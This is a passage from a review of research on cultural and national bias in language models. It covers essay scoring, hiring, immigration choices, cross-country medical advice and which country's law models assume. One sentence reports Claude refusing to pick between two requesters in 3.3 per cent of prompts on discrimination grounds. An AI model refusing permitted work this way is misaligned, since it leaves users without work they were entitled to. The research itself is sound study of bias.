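Gayed offers two explanations. The model may be reacting to features of style that the marking scheme doesn't penalise, or the essays may differ in quality within a band. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, so if the German speakers' essays in it deserved a 5 more often, a fair marker would give them a higher average score.

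Comparing two sets of figures from the study supports the second explanation. The table shows the share of each group's essays that the examiners put in the high band, and how many standard deviations the model's scores were above or below the average for essays in the same band.

| First language | Share in the high band | Model's scores compared with band average |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
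| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The languages fall in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Real differences in quality would produce this pattern, because a group whose essays are better overall will usually also have better essays within each band. Quality also explains the results for Hindi and Italian better than a preference for European languages does. Still, a model that gave too much weight to fluent English could produce a similar order. Gayed notes that the examiners' exact marks, or a second round of human marking, could show which explanation is right.

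Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Non-native speakers of English wrote 561 of the essays. In a separate session, the model guessed each writer's language background. When it gave a definite guess, it was right 75 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the topic. On some topics, its scores for non-native writers were further from the human scores when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

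This doesn't show that GPT-4o marked these writers down for being foreign. The scoring prompt didn't mention language background, and the essays easiest to recognise as non-native probably contain the most unusual language, which could make them harder to score. Five of the six topics also had only 26 to 60 non-native writers each. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with first language.

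Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, found no added bias when they had enough training data. They trained BERT, a much older and smaller language model, to score short science answers by Californian eighth-graders from 0 to 2. On questions with about 30,000 answers from English learners, human markers scored other students higher than learners by a median of 0.539 points. The model trained on the natural mix of students produced almost the same gap, 0.543. On questions with only about 200 answers from learners, a model trained on equal numbers of learners and other students produced a smaller gap than the human markers did (0.373 compared with 0.490).

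The people who graded these science answers were looking for correct ideas, so the result is consistent with the small style penalties in mathematics and programming. But a model that learns from human grades can match them closely and still be unfair, because it will also learn any bias the graders had.

### Names and backgrounds on résumés

Experiments that change only an applicant's apparent background have had mixed results. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one male and one female for each of six backgrounds (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American). They changed names, pronouns, club memberships and a few descriptive words, but kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, estimated a salary for each version.

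Every model gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by 1 to 3 per cent. The differences between ethnic groups were less consistent from model to model. In a separate check, four of the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, so the inconsistency was not simply a failure to notice the cues. Even a consistent difference between groups would have been hard to interpret, because the Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions listed an extra language, which an employer might value for its own sake.

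Earlier studies that Keita and colleagues review also conflict. In one, models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails. In another, adding realistic context to the prompt led models to favour Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Human employers have discriminated more consistently. A review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries found widespread ethnic discrimination in hiring that had changed little over time.

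A model can also treat individuals unfairly even when the average difference between groups is zero. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing only the name on a résumé changed individual scores, but in no consistent direction. Two applicants may then get different scores because of their names. Rao and colleagues tested for average differences between groups, so their null result on Indian names doesn't rule out this kind of unfairness.

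A résumé can still contain clues to a person's background after the name is removed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) studied how well models can infer ethnic and cultural background from Australian résumés without names or other identifying details. It cautions that inferring an applicant's background doesn't prove an effect on hiring.

### Nationality in immigration decisions

For *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose one applicant from each of 10,000 randomly generated pairs. The profiles varied in nine ways, including nationality, education, English and job plans. Mao and Zhao took the design from an earlier experiment by Hainmueller and Hopkins, so the models' choices can be compared with people's.

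Mao and Zhao say that most nationality effects were not statistically significant. This is true of GPT-3.5, for which three of nine countries differed significantly from India, the country they used for comparison. For GPT-4, five of the nine did. The study reports these effects as coefficients (b) in a logit model, which can be converted into the probability of choosing one of two applicants who differ in only one respect:

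probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

GPT-4's coefficient for Iraq was 0.36, which means the model would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent means no preference. The table gives this and other examples.

| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German over Indian | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Polish over Indian | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Mexican over Indian | 51% | 47% | 44% |
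| Iraqi over Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| Broken English over fluent English | 42% | 9% | 13% |
| Job contract over plans to look for work | 65% | 91% | 99% |

Nationality had a modest effect on the models' decisions, while language and job plans often decided the outcome. In the original experiment, being Iraqi affected people's choices more than speaking broken English did, and the reverse was true for the models. The two tasks differed slightly, because the people said whom they would personally prefer to admit. An immigration officer may legitimately consider English, so its large effect isn't necessarily bias. But a policy that ignored nationality and weighed English this heavily would still favour applicants from some countries.

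The models' explanations poorly predicted their choices, so an audit of the explanations alone would have pointed to the wrong biases. In separate interviews, both models described Germany and France favourably and rated Poland lower because of its weaker economy. GPT-4 also suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. In the experiment, however, GPT-4 significantly favoured Polish, Iraqi and Sudanese applicants over Indian ones, and did not significantly favour French ones.

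### Requests from richer and poorer countries

AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, found that stated origin had a much stronger effect when models had no other basis for choosing. Each model played a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two people of the same academic rank, one from the Global North and the other from the Global South. The researchers tested all 2,560 pairings of 32 northern and 80 southern countries, in both orders.

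They also estimated what each model would do if the two countries had the same income per person.

| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimate for equal incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favoured people from poorer countries, whatever their region. They nearly always chose people from Ethiopia and Rwanda, but seldom chose people from Qatar, which the study also classes as part of the Global South. At equal incomes, Claude showed no clear preference, Gemini slightly favoured the Global South and GPT-4o tended to favour the Global North. These estimates are less certain than the overall percentages, because the southern country was richer in only 6 per cent of pairs. The two small models favoured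 the Global North regardless of income.

The order of the names also affected Llama's choices. It chose the first person in 95 per cent of prompts when the northerner came first, but in only 55 per cent when the southerner did. Averaging the two orders removes most of this effect and still leaves a preference for the north. As in the cover-letter experiment, testing only one version of the prompt would have given a misleading result.

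AlDahoul and colleagues also had the models choose between four people of different academic rank from the same country. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini nearly always did too. Claude preferred PhD candidates for articles and datasets, but tenured professors for the CV. The prompt may explain part of the preference for PhD candidates, because it mentioned their dissertation research but gave no purpose for the professors. Region had almost no effect on these choices, except that Llama chose PhD candidates more often when all four people came from the Global South.

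Favouring a poorer country can be a reasonable tie-breaker, since a researcher in Ethiopia is less likely to have a subscription to the journal. But a country's income is a crude guide to one person's needs. Claude refused to pick anyone in 3.3 per cent of prompts, typically on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discrimination, although it made such choices in nearly all the others.

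In a pilot study, the researchers gave each model one request at a time, and every model approved every request, whatever the country. The preferences appeared only when the models had to turn someone down. Employers and universities also have to reject people, but their applicants are seldom identical. The experiment did not test whether nationality would still matter if the models knew something relevant about each person, such as how they planned to use the data.

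## Do models carry one culture's medicine into another's?

Some people with depression mainly tell a doctor about sadness or loss of interest, while others mainly mention tiredness or pain. Clinical researchers have found that bodily complaints are more common in several East Asian groups and emotional ones in Western groups. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which 60 per cent of Malaysian Chinese patients came with bodily symptoms, against 13 per cent of white Australians.

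A model that recognises depression only as Americans describe it could miss it in patients elsewhere. Models can also make the opposite mistake and change a correct diagnosis because of a medically irrelevant cultural detail. A preference for a drug over a traditional remedy is harder to judge, because it may be sound where the evidence favours the drug.

### Depression in six countries

Sakai and colleagues told models to answer as a person with depression from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India. The model then picked one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of which were bodily, such as fatigue and disturbed sleep. Some prompts gave only the nationality, while others also told the model to consider the person's cultural background. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and calculated:

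alignment = (share of bodily symptoms chosen for Eastern personas) − (share chosen for Western personas)

If 45 per cent of a model's choices were bodily for the Eastern personas and 35 per cent for the Western ones (invented figures), its alignment would be 0.10. Any alignment above zero matches the clinical pattern.

Five models were each tested with two kinds of prompt and three limits on how many symptoms to pick, which gave 30 settings. Only three of these settings matched the clinical pattern in English. The differences were mostly small, typically 0.03 to 0.05 in either direction when the model picked three or five symptoms.

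The models narrowed the differences between cultures, though, rather than treating everyone as a Westerner. Whatever the nationality, they most often chose fatigue, depressed mood and loss of interest. When the prompt named no culture, their choices resembled those for Eastern and Western personas about equally. This narrowing does some good, since fatigue is a bodily symptom and the models chose it often for everyone.

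Sakai and colleagues then asked the questions about Japanese, Chinese and Indian patients in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi respectively. Alignment rose in 15 of the 30 settings but did not rise significantly overall. Only a small DeepSeek model improved reliably, and GPT-4o did worse throughout. DeepSeek's gain is ambiguous because the prompts about Western patients stayed in English. When asked in English to pick only one symptom, DeepSeek strongly favoured depressed mood. If it chose more randomly in other languages, its share of bodily symptoms would rise regardless of what it had learned about Japanese or Indian patients.

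These results are weak evidence about the models people use now. Four of the five models tested were small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the fifth was GPT-4o, an older model.

The clinical pattern that the test relies on also depends partly on whether researchers interview patients or give them questionnaires, and it doesn't necessarily hold for less typical bodily symptoms. Sakai and colleagues suggest that mental health chatbots could emphasise bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries. Asking every user about both bodily and psychological symptoms seems safer, because 40 per cent of the Malaysian Chinese patients did not present with bodily symptoms.

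Models may also judge the same complaint more or less serious depending on the language of the prompt. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated depression as more severe and advised seeing a therapist more often when prompted in English than in Chinese. The study compares this with a similar effect of language on people and links it to cultural alignment. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Xu and Hu in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 also judged depression less severe in Chinese, but Xu and Hu treat this as an error. Their view is more convincing when the person asking needs treatment, because advice that matches local attitudes can harm them, as with the family dilemmas.

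### Cultural details in exam questions

In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) tested whether irrelevant details could mislead a model. They had a language model add details about Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians to 150 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams.

Some versions added only a label, such as "a 31-year-old Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city". Others added only context, such as symptoms that started during evening prayer at a mosque, and a third set added both. In a neutral version, the patient arrived with a family member and showed identification. A clinician confirmed that none of the additions changed the correct answer. Including the originals, there were 1,650 questions.

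The table shows each model's accuracy on the neutral version and how many percentage points it gained or lost with cultural details, averaged over the three groups. MedGemma is Google's medical model.

| Model | Neutral version | Label only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | −0.2 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% | −0.2 | −0.4 | −7.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.7% | −3.1 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
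| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | −0.7 | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.7% | −0.7 | +0.7 | −2.7 |

Rezaei and Shakeri conclude that models are more sensitive to labels than to context, but the accuracy figures support this only weakly. For four of the five models, a label alone lowered accuracy by less than one point, or about one question in 150. The larger drops came when a label and context were combined. Compared with the original questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell 2.2 points with a label and 6.2 with both, but the neutral sentence about identification had already lowered it by 2.0.

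GPT-5.2's loss of 4.2 points is about six questions. The study reports an extremely strong statistical result for every model, which is implausible when accuracies differ by only a few questions. Its confidence intervals are more believable and show clear losses only for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma 4B. The combined versions also changed each question in two places, while the neutral version added one sentence, so part of the loss may come from the amount of editing.

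As with scores for résumés, a small average change can hide large changes in individual cases. When the researchers asked Llama to explain briefly before answering, it was only about one point less accurate on questions with both details than on the originals. But it changed its answer on nearly a third of the questions, and new correct answers offset most of the new mistakes.

Some explanations suggest how the details misled the models, which assumed without support that a disease was more common in the patient's group or attributed symptoms to a diet that the question never mentioned. More than half of the explanations that referred to culture ended in a wrong answer. This doesn't prove that the cultural detail caused the error, because a model may resort to such details when a question is hard. The count of 210 wrong answers for DeepSeek-R1 with both details can't be right, because the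 model's accuracy of 87 per cent on 441 questions allows only about 56.

A doctor's nationality can also affect whether a model follows the doctor's answer. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) gave models a physician's answer along with the physician's national background. GPT-4o followed correct answers from an American 74.4 per cent of the time and from a Cameroonian 69.8 per cent. It also followed the American's wrong answers more often, at 10.9 per cent compared with 8.4. Claude Sonnet 5 and a Qwen model also followed Americans most, whether they were right or wrong. Nationality had a smaller effect than the physician's professional authority, but it is no evidence that an answer is correct.

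### Whose guidelines apply?

Doctors in different countries can read the same research and still follow different guidelines. Bui and colleagues explain that American osteoporosis guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the guidelines in German-speaking countries use a calculator with around 50. A model that gives a German doctor the American method is applying the wrong country's standard, even if the method is medically reasonable.

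In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale with BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work with American and International editions. They found 731 points on which the editions differed, such as the threshold for a diagnosis or the first drug to try, and wrote two versions of a patient case for each. They then gave seven of Google's Gemini models the cases and the region that applied, and asked what to do.

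The models followed the relevant edition in about 69 per cent of the American cases and 58 per cent of the International ones, a gap of 11.1 points. Some answers used British terms, such as NHS pathways or Hartmann's solution (a fluid given by drip), but applied criteria more typical of the United States. A British reader could easily mistake such an answer for British advice.

Web search raised the International score by 4.2 points and hardly affected the American one. Giving the models the correct edition raised the International score by 18.9 points, but the American score rose too, so a gap of 5.4 points remained. Unfamiliarity with the guidelines can't fully explain the remaining gap, since the models were given the text. The International cases may be harder, partly because that edition combines guidance from Britain, Europe, Oceania and the United States.

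Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the answers. The grader gave the same rating as physicians on 89 per cent of 200 test cases, but all 200 cases came from American guidance. Even so, the results show that the models could follow foreign guidelines when given them. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the wrong region's guideline, the models tended to follow it and scored lower than they had with no guideline.

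A smaller study shows why comparisons between countries need care. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (2025), researchers in Canada, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom each gave ChatGPT-4.5 the same 54 cases about bowel cancer screening and follow-up.

| Country | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| Italy | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Romania | 22 | 32 | 0 |
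| United Kingdom | 30 | 17 | 7 |

Italy had the most fully correct answers, which doesn't fit a simple bias towards English-speaking countries. Romania had the fewest, but was the only country with no incorrect answers. The standard for a correct answer also differed between countries. Italy and Romania had no national guidelines covering every case, so two surgeons in each country judged the answers by local practice. Asking in Italian instead of English added one fully correct answer, and asking in Romanian didn't change the total.

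Medical knowledge can also vary for reasons that no guideline mentions. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected the questions in *AfriMed-QA* from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. They point out that a rash looks different on dark skin, that cancer patients often reach a doctor later than in Western countries, and that some drugs and equipment may be unavailable. GPT-4o scored about 9 points lower on the African experts' exam questions than on American ones. But nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, and the models did better on questions that named African places than on those that did not. Unfamiliarity with Africa may therefore not be the main cause of the gap.

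A test can itself impose one country's medicine on another. Bui and colleagues describe Dey and colleagues' study of a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. Its dietary advice lost marks on HealthBench, a set of medical test questions with scoring rules, because the fish it listed did not match an American list. Advice on breastfeeding also lost marks for leaving out US federal law. Training a model to score well on such a test could make it less useful in India.

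### Drugs and herbal remedies

Most tests of guidelines compare versions of modern scientific medicine, or biomedicine. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour biomedicine over African herbal remedies. They collected more than 100 remedies from ten countries and kept only those that published research reported to be comparable to an established drug in effectiveness and safety. Without that filter, a preference for the drug might only reflect evidence that it worked better.

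One test measured how often three small medical models gave a drug at least as high a probability as a herbal remedy when completing a description of a patient. With no examples or special instructions, the share was about 73 per cent for one model and 80 per cent for the other two. This may partly reflect vocabulary, because a model can give a common drug name a higher probability than a rare plant name without favouring the drug as a treatment.

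Results were less consistent on a multiple-choice test in which each question offered two herbal remedies and two drugs. When the models were given only the four options, most chose herbs and drugs about equally often, but one model with 70 billion parameters chose herbs 79 per cent of the time. These medical models therefore do not uniformly favour drugs.

The full version of each question described the patient and asked which traditional plant was most appropriate. All five models then mostly chose herbs, as asked, but 42 to 50 per cent of the herbs they chose were wrong. One model did no better than chance at telling the right plant from the wrong one. Instructing such a model to respect local medicine could make it recommend more herbs without helping it choose the right ones.

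Nimo and colleagues accept that answers favouring drugs are "not inherently wrong", but argue that they may have little practical value where people rely on traditional medicine. That is a fair point about a skin wash for someone far from a pharmacy, but a much weaker one about malaria, which can kill. The paper's example of a well-adapted answer mentions bitter leaf, a remedy widely used in Nigeria. A chatbot could reasonably discuss bitter leaf with a patient who already takes it, but presenting it as a replacement for an effective drug would be dangerous unless strong evidence showed it worked as well. The researchers concede that the herb and the drug may not be equivalent in every case.

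### Answering within Tibetan medicine

When someone asks what a particular tradition teaches, it matters less which treatment works best. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,719 questions in Tibetan about Tibetan medicine, which explains illness as an imbalance of three humours. Each multiple-choice question had one correct answer and three wrong ones: a mistake within Tibetan medicine, an answer from traditional Chinese medicine and an answer from biomedicine. Without examples, the six models' average scores ranged from 40.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 60.6 per cent for Qwen3.5, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

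The researchers report that the models' errors drift towards outside traditions, which they measure as follows:

drift = ln((Chinese answers + biomedical answers + 0.5) / (wrong Tibetan answers + 0.5))

They treat any score above zero as drift, and every model scored above 0.48. But two of the three wrong options come from outside Tibetan medicine, so a model that picked wrong answers at random would score about 0.69 (ln 2). Claude had the highest score, 0.91, which means about 71 per cent of its wrong answers came from outside Tibetan medicine, compared with 67 per cent for random errors. The scores are therefore poor evidence that the models favour other traditions.

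A follow-up test is more convincing. It gave each model only treatment questions that the model had already answered correctly, and offered three answers, each correct in a different tradition. The wording still made clear that the setting was Tibetan medicine. Four of the models kept the Tibetan answer 72 to 85 per cent of the time, but Claude kept it only about 58 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 50 per cent.

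In a further version, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answer from each model's preferred outside tradition with one that was wrong even within that tradition. DeepSeek still chose the wrong Chinese answer 40.5 per cent of the time, more often than the correct Tibetan one (24 per cent). The other models chose the wrong outside answer in less than 12 per cent of cases. Evidence that biomedicine works better doesn't justify DeepSeek's errors, because its answers were wrong in both the tradition the question was about and the tradition the answers came from.

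The influence is sometimes Chinese rather than Western. Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned slightly towards biomedical errors, while the Chinese models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek leaned towards Chinese medicine. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Tibetan and Chinese medical terms look alike, which would make even a model with no special exposure to Chinese medicine more likely to choose Chinese answers.

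### Comparisons with doctors in several countries

*GP or ChatGPT?* provides the closest comparison with practising doctors. Models and general practitioners in several countries assessed 24 written cases, half of which called for an antibiotic. The models chose suitable antibiotics about as accurately as the doctors in every country, probably because similar drugs work everywhere. But the models scored highest when judged by American guidelines, and the doctors more reliably cited and applied their own country's rules.

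That study measures who follows guidelines better, which only partly shows what doctors do. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* cites a European evaluation in which adherence to guidelines ranged from 58 to 86 per cent. No international study appears to have compared models' predictions with doctors' decisions yet, as one has with teachers' opinions.

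Bui and colleagues provide a partial exception, although they asked about a principle rather than about patients. They surveyed 170 medical professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture associated with the language. In the United States, 57 per cent supported adaptation, compared with 47 per cent in Spain and 35 per cent in Germany. Only the difference between the United States and Germany was statistically significant.

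Eleven open-weight models then answered as medical professionals from the same countries. On average, they chose the same answer in every language 84 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent of the real professionals. Naming the country made little difference. So the models showed both a large level error and compression, much as most models did with teachers.

The survey question combines two separate issues. A doctor could firmly believe that advice should follow local guidelines and still object to a model that guesses the country from the language, because someone who writes in Spanish could be in Madrid, Oaxaca or Buenos Aires.

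## Which country's law do models assume?

Guessing a user's country from their language is even riskier in law than in medicine. The same drug will work for Spanish speakers in Madrid and Buenos Aires, but they face different time limits for challenging a dismissal from work.

Law and public administration also give a sharper test of bias than opinion surveys do, because their questions have correct answers that vary by jurisdiction and that anyone can look up. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, call such questions "region-conditional". Examples include questions about speed limits, voting ages and professional licences.

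In one study, models answered multiple-choice questions, mostly from local exams, in the original language and in English translation. On questions whose answers depend on the region, Claude Opus 4.7 got 75.9 per cent right in the original language and 67.7 per cent in English. On subjects such as mathematics, where the country makes no difference, its score fell by only one point in translation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also lost more on the region-dependent questions. The models therefore seem to use the language of a question as a clue to the region, although machine translation errors could explain part of the drop.

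### Sixty questions that name no country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how models respond when the user doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", about taxes, work, benefits, health care and legal rights, and removed the names of countries, laws and agencies. A bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Chinese.

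Seven models answered them, four American (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese (two Qwen models and one from DeepSeek). The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. They tested the models with no system prompt, with an instruction to give a direct and concise answer, and with a demand for a "single best response". That made 60 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 answers.

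A bilingual annotator read every answer without knowing which model wrote it, and recorded which country's rules the answer mainly used. A second annotator checked a sample of 150 answers and agreed with the first on 125. The table combines the results for all seven models.

| System prompt | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | No particular country |
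|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Direct and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Direct and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

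Without a system prompt, the models defaulted to Chinese rules in Chinese about twice as often as they defaulted to US rules in English. When they had to give a single answer, the share of US rules in English tripled to 74.5 per cent, while the share of Chinese rules in Chinese barely changed, at 53.3 per cent. Asking for a concise answer had little effect on either share.

All seven models leaned in the same direction under all three system prompts. When required to give one answer in English, the Chinese models used US rules more often (81.1 per cent) than the American models did (69.6 per cent). As with values, the developer's country poorly predicted which country's law a model used by default.

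The Chinese prompts did contain some clues about which country was meant. They used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one used the official name of a mainland procedure for challenging government decisions. A human reader might have assumed mainland China too. Wang and Suresh accept that they can't separate the effect of language from the effect of wording.

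### Unemployment insurance in Munich

Suppose a Chinese engineer in Munich is about to lose her job and types one of the 60 prompts, "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", into a chatbot. Neither English nor Chinese would indicate that she is in Germany. Going by the averages without a system prompt, she has roughly a one in four chance of getting US rules if she asks in English, and about an even chance of getting Chinese rules if she asks in Chinese.

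If a worker in Germany asks about unemployment benefits, an answer based on American law would probably tell her that each state runs its own scheme and that she should apply to a state agency. Germany has a national scheme, and employees generally have to register as looking for work three months before their job ends, or within three days of finding out if they have less notice. Registering late can cost a week's benefit, so the American answer could lose her money even if it were accurate for Ohio.

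Nearly half of the English answers covered several countries, which would help her only if Germany was one of them. A general answer about unemployment insurance wouldn't mislead her, but it would leave out the deadline.

The one-in-four figure probably overstates the danger, because the annotator gave the same label to an answer that opened with "In the United States" and to one that used US rules without saying so. The engineer would notice the US assumption in the first answer. There was also no label for answers that asked which country the user meant, so the audit can't show how often models already ask.

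People also tend to ask fuller questions than these prompts. For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots in English. Some named a place, such as one about calculating VAT in the Philippines. Others, such as "When was the first child labor law passed?", did not. The researchers put the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini 3.1 model, then had another model check whether the answers assumed an American setting without a cue in the question.

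About 9 per cent did so without web search and 13 per cent with it, although searching lowered the rate for Gemini. These rates are lower than in Wang and Suresh's audit partly because only 247 of the questions were about law. Many of the others covered topics such as diet or relationships, where the country often makes little difference.

### American answers and large neighbours

A model that doesn't default to the United States when answering a question in Spanish can still choose the wrong Spanish-speaking country. *Location Not Found* measured both this error and the American default described earlier. That default made American answers in other languages about twice as common as they should have been.

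Mor-Lan and colleagues also looked at how the American answers came up. In 17.5 per cent of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unprompted. In 8.7 per cent, different answers were valid in different parts of the language area, and the model favoured the one that matched the United States. In 6.5 per cent, the American answer replaced the local one. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

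This helps explain why the study's results differ from Wang and Suresh's, in which Chinese prompts almost never produced US rules. Wang and Suresh would have labelled an answer with both local and American rules as covering several countries. *Location Not Found* also averaged over 11 languages, most of which have less online text than Chinese.

To measure the preference among countries that share a language, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated:

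representation = (country's share of the model's answers) / (country's share of the correct answers)

A score of 1 is neutral. In Spanish, the models over-represented Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

A country with ten times as many speakers of the language scored about 0.19 higher on average. But the number of speakers, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation between countries. Spain was over-represented despite having far fewer people than Mexico, so how much people have written about a country may also matter.

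The study's results by subject may understate how often models assume American law. In the law category, the rate of American answers was only 5 percentage points above what correct answers would produce, but the category had just three questions, on jaywalking, paid holiday and pepper spray. Questions about the drinking age and parental leave, which are also matters of law, were in a category called "State and Country", where the excess was 30 points.

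### Can models apply the right law once they know which it is?

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying the laws of China, California and Germany to the same facts. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

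The test contains 6,149 multiple-choice and matching questions on 55 legal issues. The questions take three forms. In the simplest, the question names one of the three places and the model picks the right conclusion. In the second, each option lists a conclusion for all three places and the model picks the correct list. In the third, the model matches each place to a conclusion from a pool. Yang and colleagues also scored the legal sources that models cited. A score of 100 means that a model cited all the right sources and no others.

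| Model | One place named | Choosing the correct list | Matching all three | Citation score, one place named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching scores that models have trouble keeping legal systems apart, but GPT-5.6 may instead have had trouble with the format of the task. It matched the Chinese conclusion correctly 47.6 per cent of the time, the Californian one 46.6 per cent and the German one 50.7 per cent. These figures are so close to its score for matching all three together that it must have got all three wrong in at least three quarters of its failures. A model that mixed up two legal systems would still get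 the third right. Gemini's results show the same pattern.

The researchers' selection of questions makes confusion about the law even less likely. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model agreed on its answer and cited suitable sources, and legally trained reviewers then checked it. The next versions of GPT and Gemini are unlikely to have lost the ability to tell German law from Californian law. The selection also inflates the near-perfect scores in the first column, because it excluded questions on which the three models disagreed.

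Models did worse when they had to find the law themselves. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned posts from a legal advice forum into 100 short problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic. They set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three models from late 2024 to identify and summarise a law that applied. Two lawyers checked the summaries against the real provisions and found errors in 45 per cent of answers for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney. Without small slips, such as a reference to the wrong subsection, the rates were 24, 37 and 46 per cent.

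For Sydney, the models did better on national law than on state law. They made errors in 39 per cent of answers that cited Australia's national employment act and in all 32 that cited the state's tenancy act. Curran and colleagues suggest that the training text contains less about the laws of smaller places. How a place organises its law may also matter, since the answers for Los Angeles drew on only 37 different laws and those for London on 78.

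Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison. *Location Not Found* gives some reason to expect that the remaining errors will lean towards the United States. When its prompts named the country, American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models than in less accurate ones.

### Cultural bias or a failure to ask?

Defaulting to US rules is cultural bias in the sense that it systematically favours one society's rules. But it differs from the biases in values and in teachers' opinions, which often remained after the prompt named a country. If the engineer in Munich mentioned Germany, a current model would probably describe the German scheme. The model's main problem is that it answers without knowing where she lives, which a lawyer would ask a stranger who came with the same question.

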